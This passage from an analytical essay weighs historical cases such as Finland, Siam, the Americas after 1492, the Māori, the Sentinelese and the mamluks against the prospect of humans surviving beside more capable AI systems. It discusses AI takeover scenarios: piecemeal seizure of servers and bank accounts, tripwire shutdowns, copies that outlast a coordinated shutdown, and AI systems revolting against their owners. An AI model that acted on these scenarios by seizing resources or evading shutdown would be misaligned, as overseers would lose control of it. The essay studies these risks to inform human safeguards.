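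An AI system might make small seizures like those Altman describes, taking control of one server or bank account at a time, each worth too little to justify shutting down an important service. Altman recommends guarding against small seizures of territory with tripwires, meaning small forces that an attacker cannot avoid fighting. The Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city, but attacking them would have meant war with the United States, Britain and France. Humans could similarly make certain kinds of unauthorised access shut down a data centre automatically, however little the AI system had taken. The shutdown would have to set the system back enough to discourage it, without disrupting the owners' work so much that they quietly disabled the mechanism after the first false alarm.

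## How far the comparison between states and AI systems holds

The argument from history for expecting humans to survive beside AI systems runs like this:

1. Weaker actors have survived beside stronger ones under certain conditions.
2. Those conditions gave the strong reasons to hold back, and the reasons did not depend on both sides being human.
3. AI systems short of dominance would have the same reasons.
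4. So humans could survive beside such systems.

Finland, Siam and Korea show that weaker actors have sometimes survived. But most of the states on the longest list disappeared, and scholars identified the protective conditions after they knew which states had lasted. A reader could therefore accept every step of the argument and still think human survival unlikely, because the conclusion is only that humans *could* survive. The claims about what motivates stronger actors, and about whether it would motivate AI systems, are more open to doubt.

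### Whether the reasons depend on being human

Thompson notes that economists have used incentives to explain cooperation among ants and termites, and expects the same reasoning to work for a superintelligence. Ants are weak evidence for this because the workers in a colony are mostly sisters, so an ant that helps its nestmates helps spread its own genes. Copies of one AI model might cooperate for a similar reason, but that would give them no reason to spare humans.

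Partnerships between species are better evidence. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, and they reduce the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop providing it. The plants and the bacteria share no culture and don't understand the arrangement. However, natural selection took a very long time to produce it, and it works only because the plant controls something the bacteria need.

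One way to test the claim among humans is to look at which protections worked between peoples with little in common. Rivalry between strong states worked, and so did the expense and danger of conquest. Britain withdrew from Afghanistan though it had no fellow feeling for the Afghans, and Britain and France left central Siam alone mainly because of their rivalry with each other. Rules and self-restraint depended much more on culture and domestic politics. European empires respected one another's colonies while seizing African land. American leaders left most of Mexico alone largely because they did not want Mexicans as fellow citizens, a worry that makes sense only in a country where new subjects can expect to vote.

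Losses in war also deter conquest partly through public opinion, not only by weakening the conqueror. About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the population. Those deaths did little to reduce American military power, but they helped turn voters against the war. Stalin, who did not answer to voters, lost more than twice as many soldiers in Finland in under four months, and made peace mainly because of the threat of a larger war. Resistance can work against a ruler who ignores public opinion, but it has to do more damage or bring in outside help.

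Human enemies need the same air, water and farmland. A victor that poisoned these would suffer too, and an army that released a plague might catch it. An AI system would not face these risks to its own health, although it would still need electricity, cooling and working machines.

Goldstein uses "fragility of culture" for the worry that peace depends on institutions and habits that may not extend to AI. Human societies developed these over a long history, while engineers will create AI agents from scratch with little knowledge of that history. Even the simple policy of treating others as they have treated you requires some similarity between the two sides, because each must be able to respond in kind. Goldstein's model predicts a substantial risk of war even though it leaves out individual leaders' motives and domestic political pressures, so showing that incentives apply to AI systems would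 not show that those incentives lead to peace.

### How AI systems differ from states

Humans can still decide whether to build more capable AI systems, whereas weak states did not decide whether their powerful neighbours would exist. Bengio and colleagues want humans not to build superintelligent agents unless they first find a way to make them safe. Humans also have a kind of power over AI systems that Finland lacked over the Soviet Union, since they choose how to train the systems, own the machines they run on and can switch those machines off.

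The ease of copying AI systems helps humans because developers can test one copy and learn something about how the others will behave. A weakness they find in one copy is probably present in all. But copying also makes a system harder to destroy. If a coordinated shutdown had a 99 per cent chance of disabling each copy, independently of the rest, it would disable all of 100 copies only 37 per cent of the time, and all of 500 copies less than 1 per cent of the time. Large models need expensive servers, which limits where they can run, but a stored copy could be run later if someone provided the servers.

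States have land and people that an enemy can threaten, but an AI system may have neither, so many of the familiar limits on war may not apply to it. Distance would also protect humans less than it has protected states, because software can act on another continent almost at once.

Speed favours AI systems too. Goldstein expects them to decide so quickly that humans would have to hurry their own decisions, which makes mistakes more likely. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites, but they had almost a week to argue before Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. In a crisis with an AI system, leaders might have less than an hour to decide.

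AI systems also work inside human economies, so they may resemble a group within a country more than a neighbouring state. Goldstein notes that most wars are now civil wars and compares humans and AI systems to two ethnic groups under one government. He argues that enslaving AI systems would give them a powerful reason to revolt, so human ownership of AI could lead to war even though it gives humans control. Politicians might also blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters from other problems.

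One precedent comes from medieval Egypt, where soldiers overthrew the family of the ruler who had owned and trained them. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought enslaved young men, known as mamluks, and trained them as elite cavalry. They served him loyally, but in 1250 they killed his son and successor, who had begun replacing them with his own favourites. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Most Egyptians lived on under them, because the new rulers depended on taxes from the land.

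Al-Salih owned and trained his soldiers, but his family lost those advantages once the soldiers no longer needed it. Most of the differences that favour humans have the same weakness. Control over training, chips and electricity is most useful before an AI system has copies or suppliers beyond human reach, and the system would keep its advantages in copying and speed after that. AI systems that are not yet dominant would therefore face many of the same incentives as states, but perhaps for a much shorter time.

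### Colonised and non-state peoples

Humans facing AI may have less in common with a recognised state than with the peoples whom states colonised. Even a small chance that this darker comparison is the right one can matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a people in the position of a recognised state has a 2 per cent chance of losing most of its population, and that a colonised people has a 60 per cent chance. If the forecaster is 90 per cent sure that humans resemble the state, the overall risk is

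(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 60) = 7.8 per cent.

More than three-quarters of that risk comes from the comparison the forecaster thinks is probably wrong.

The Americas after 1492 are the largest case. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492, with the middle half of the results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. About six million remained in 1600, a fall of 90 per cent.

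Most of the deaths came from diseases new to the continent. One such disease often killed about 30 per cent of the people it reached. If eight arrive one after another, and each kills 30 per cent of those still alive, just under 6 per cent (0.7⁸) survive. War, slavery and famine added to the deaths, partly because too few people were healthy enough to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Earlier estimates of the loss run from 40 to 95 per cent, and Koch and colleagues included every published population estimate without judging its quality. Guesses about ancient populations have a minimum but no obvious maximum, so combining them may push the total up. In *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed*, the historian Sean Manning mentions a DNA study that found a loss of only 50 per cent, though he thinks this is hard to reconcile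 with other evidence. Baldwin's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* describes research showing that North American populations peaked before Europeans arrived, so Europeans did not cause all of the decline from that peak.

Other genetic evidence points to a severe collapse. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* uses the genomes of 33 Indigenous people from Mexico to estimate effective population size, a measure of how many people passed on their genes. Effective population size fell 95 per cent, from about 94,100 to 4,800, and was lowest around 200 years ago. The sample is small and the measure is not a headcount, but the result does not depend on the colonial records used for most other estimates.

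Disease weakens the comparison with AI in one way, because Europeans mostly did not choose to spread these epidemics. The deaths therefore provide little evidence of how a strong power behaves when it weighs the gains from attacking. The epidemics also show a danger that the record of states tends to hide. Neither deterrence nor a treaty can stop harm that nobody intends, such as pollution from an AI system's factories.

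The Māori of New Zealand survived inside the society that colonised them. They numbered perhaps 100,000 when the British explorer James Cook arrived in 1769, and about 42,000 by 1896, after epidemics, wars among themselves with imported muskets, and wars with the British. They had signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, but the government later confiscated large areas of their land, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". In 1975 Parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims under the treaty, and the tribunal has helped Māori groups win land and compensation. Almost 900,000 people identified as Māori in the 2023 census. The treaty did little to protect Māori while they were losing their land, but it became useful after opinion in the stronger society changed, because Māori had survived to make claims under it.

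The Sentinelese have survived by staying apart. They live on India's North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and drive visitors away with spears and bows. India could easily occupy the island, but it has an "eyes on, hands off" policy and bans outsiders from coming within five kilometres, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe*. Minority Rights Group estimates that there are 250 to 300 Sentinelese. It also reports that the Great Andamanese, who lived on more accessible islands nearby, fell from about 5,000 people to 36 in roughly a century.

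Distance from other settlements and India's restraint have both helped the Sentinelese, and that restraint depends partly on Indian public opinion. In Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls*, a campaigner describes decades of work to defend the no-contact policy, and dismay when India's Home Ministry relaxed the rules on foreign visitors to promote tourism. An AI system might similarly leave a few people alone if it cared about them or had no use for their home. That would do little to protect the billions of people who live near farms, mines and power stations, which the system might have a use for.

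Other isolated peoples are in more danger because outsiders want their land. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups that avoid contact, in ten countries, and finds that logging, mining or other commercial projects threaten 96 per cent of them. It warns that almost half could disappear within ten years. Survival International campaigns for these groups, and the warning is a judgement about current threats rather than a measured rate. But its figure for deaths from disease in the Brazilian Amazon, typically more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people, is close to the losses after 1492.

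### Other species

Bengio and colleagues think that even comparisons between human groups may be too hopeful. They argue that peace between two self-preserving parties is stable while each can destroy the other, but that this reason for peace disappears if one side finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. They expect sufficiently capable AI agents to find such a way, and to need nothing from humans that would make a deal worthwhile. They therefore compare AI to an invasive species, which can do harm without intending to, just as people have driven many species to extinction without meaning to.

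French nuclear strategists recognised that peace can survive a large imbalance as long as the weaker side keeps some chance of doing serious damage. But threats cannot deter an attacker that is certain to win unharmed, so the argument of Bengio and colleagues is strongest for AI systems at or near dominance.

An obvious objection is that animals cannot bargain. Grace (2023) develops it in reply to people who dismiss trade with AI by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or moving out of people's kitchens. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, much less than a human cleaner would charge. People cannot hire ants because they cannot explain the job or the payment to them. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle would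 not apply to trade between humans and AI.

The ants' inability to talk may matter less than their inability to understand a new task or keep a promise, and a far more capable AI might find humans similarly limited. But humans don't need to understand everything an AI does to make a simple deal with it. Long-tailed macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and return them for food. They can do this without a shared language because they hold something the tourists want and people at the temple tolerate them.

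Grace also concedes that ants can do things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that people can. Even then, humans could offer to move out of the way, which might take an AI less effort than killing them. The colonial record suggests that such an offer may do little to protect them. The Cherokee negotiated with the United States in English, hired lawyers and won in the Supreme Court, and the government still removed them from their land. Being able to bargain puts humans in a better position than a native species facing an invasive one, but not obviously a better one than the Cherokee were in.

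*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a more hopeful comparison with mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. It models humans and AI systems that depend on each other under rules that limit conflict. In its simulations, well-governed partnerships settle into stable coexistence, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination or leave one side with few benefits. Because the model assumes that each side has something to offer the other and that the governing rules work, it is more useful for understanding how to manage a partnership than whether a much stronger AI would stay in one.

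### When a state dies and its people live

The rates of state death alone are a poor guide to how many people survived, because conquerors usually wanted subjects. After William of Normandy conquered England in 1066, his followers took the estates of almost all the English nobles. Most peasants kept farming the same fields and owed their rents to new lords. William had little to gain from an empty kingdom, though he did lay waste to much of northern England after revolts there, and many people starved.

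In British conquests, the fate of the conquered people depended heavily on what the conqueror wanted. In Bengal, the East India Company wanted taxes, so it needed people to farm the land. That need gave them only limited protection, because the Company kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. In Tasmania, British colonists wanted pasture for sheep. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when the colonists arrived in 1803. After killings, disease and exile, only 47 remained in the government's settlement by 1847, although other families survived elsewhere and have thousands of descendants today.

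A state can also survive while many of its people die. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people, around a fifth of the population. Cambodia remained a sovereign state, so a list of state deaths would record no loss there during those four years. Vietnam's invasion ended the killing, but the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat because many governments refused to recognise a regime that a foreign army had installed.

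The history of states is a misleading guide to the future of humans and AI in two directions. It makes conquest look deadlier than it usually was, since most conquered peoples survived. But they survived largely because their conquerors had a use for them. An AI system that needed only land, machines and electricity would be closer to the sheep farmers of Tasmania, who wanted land, than to the tax collectors of Bengal, who needed people to tax.
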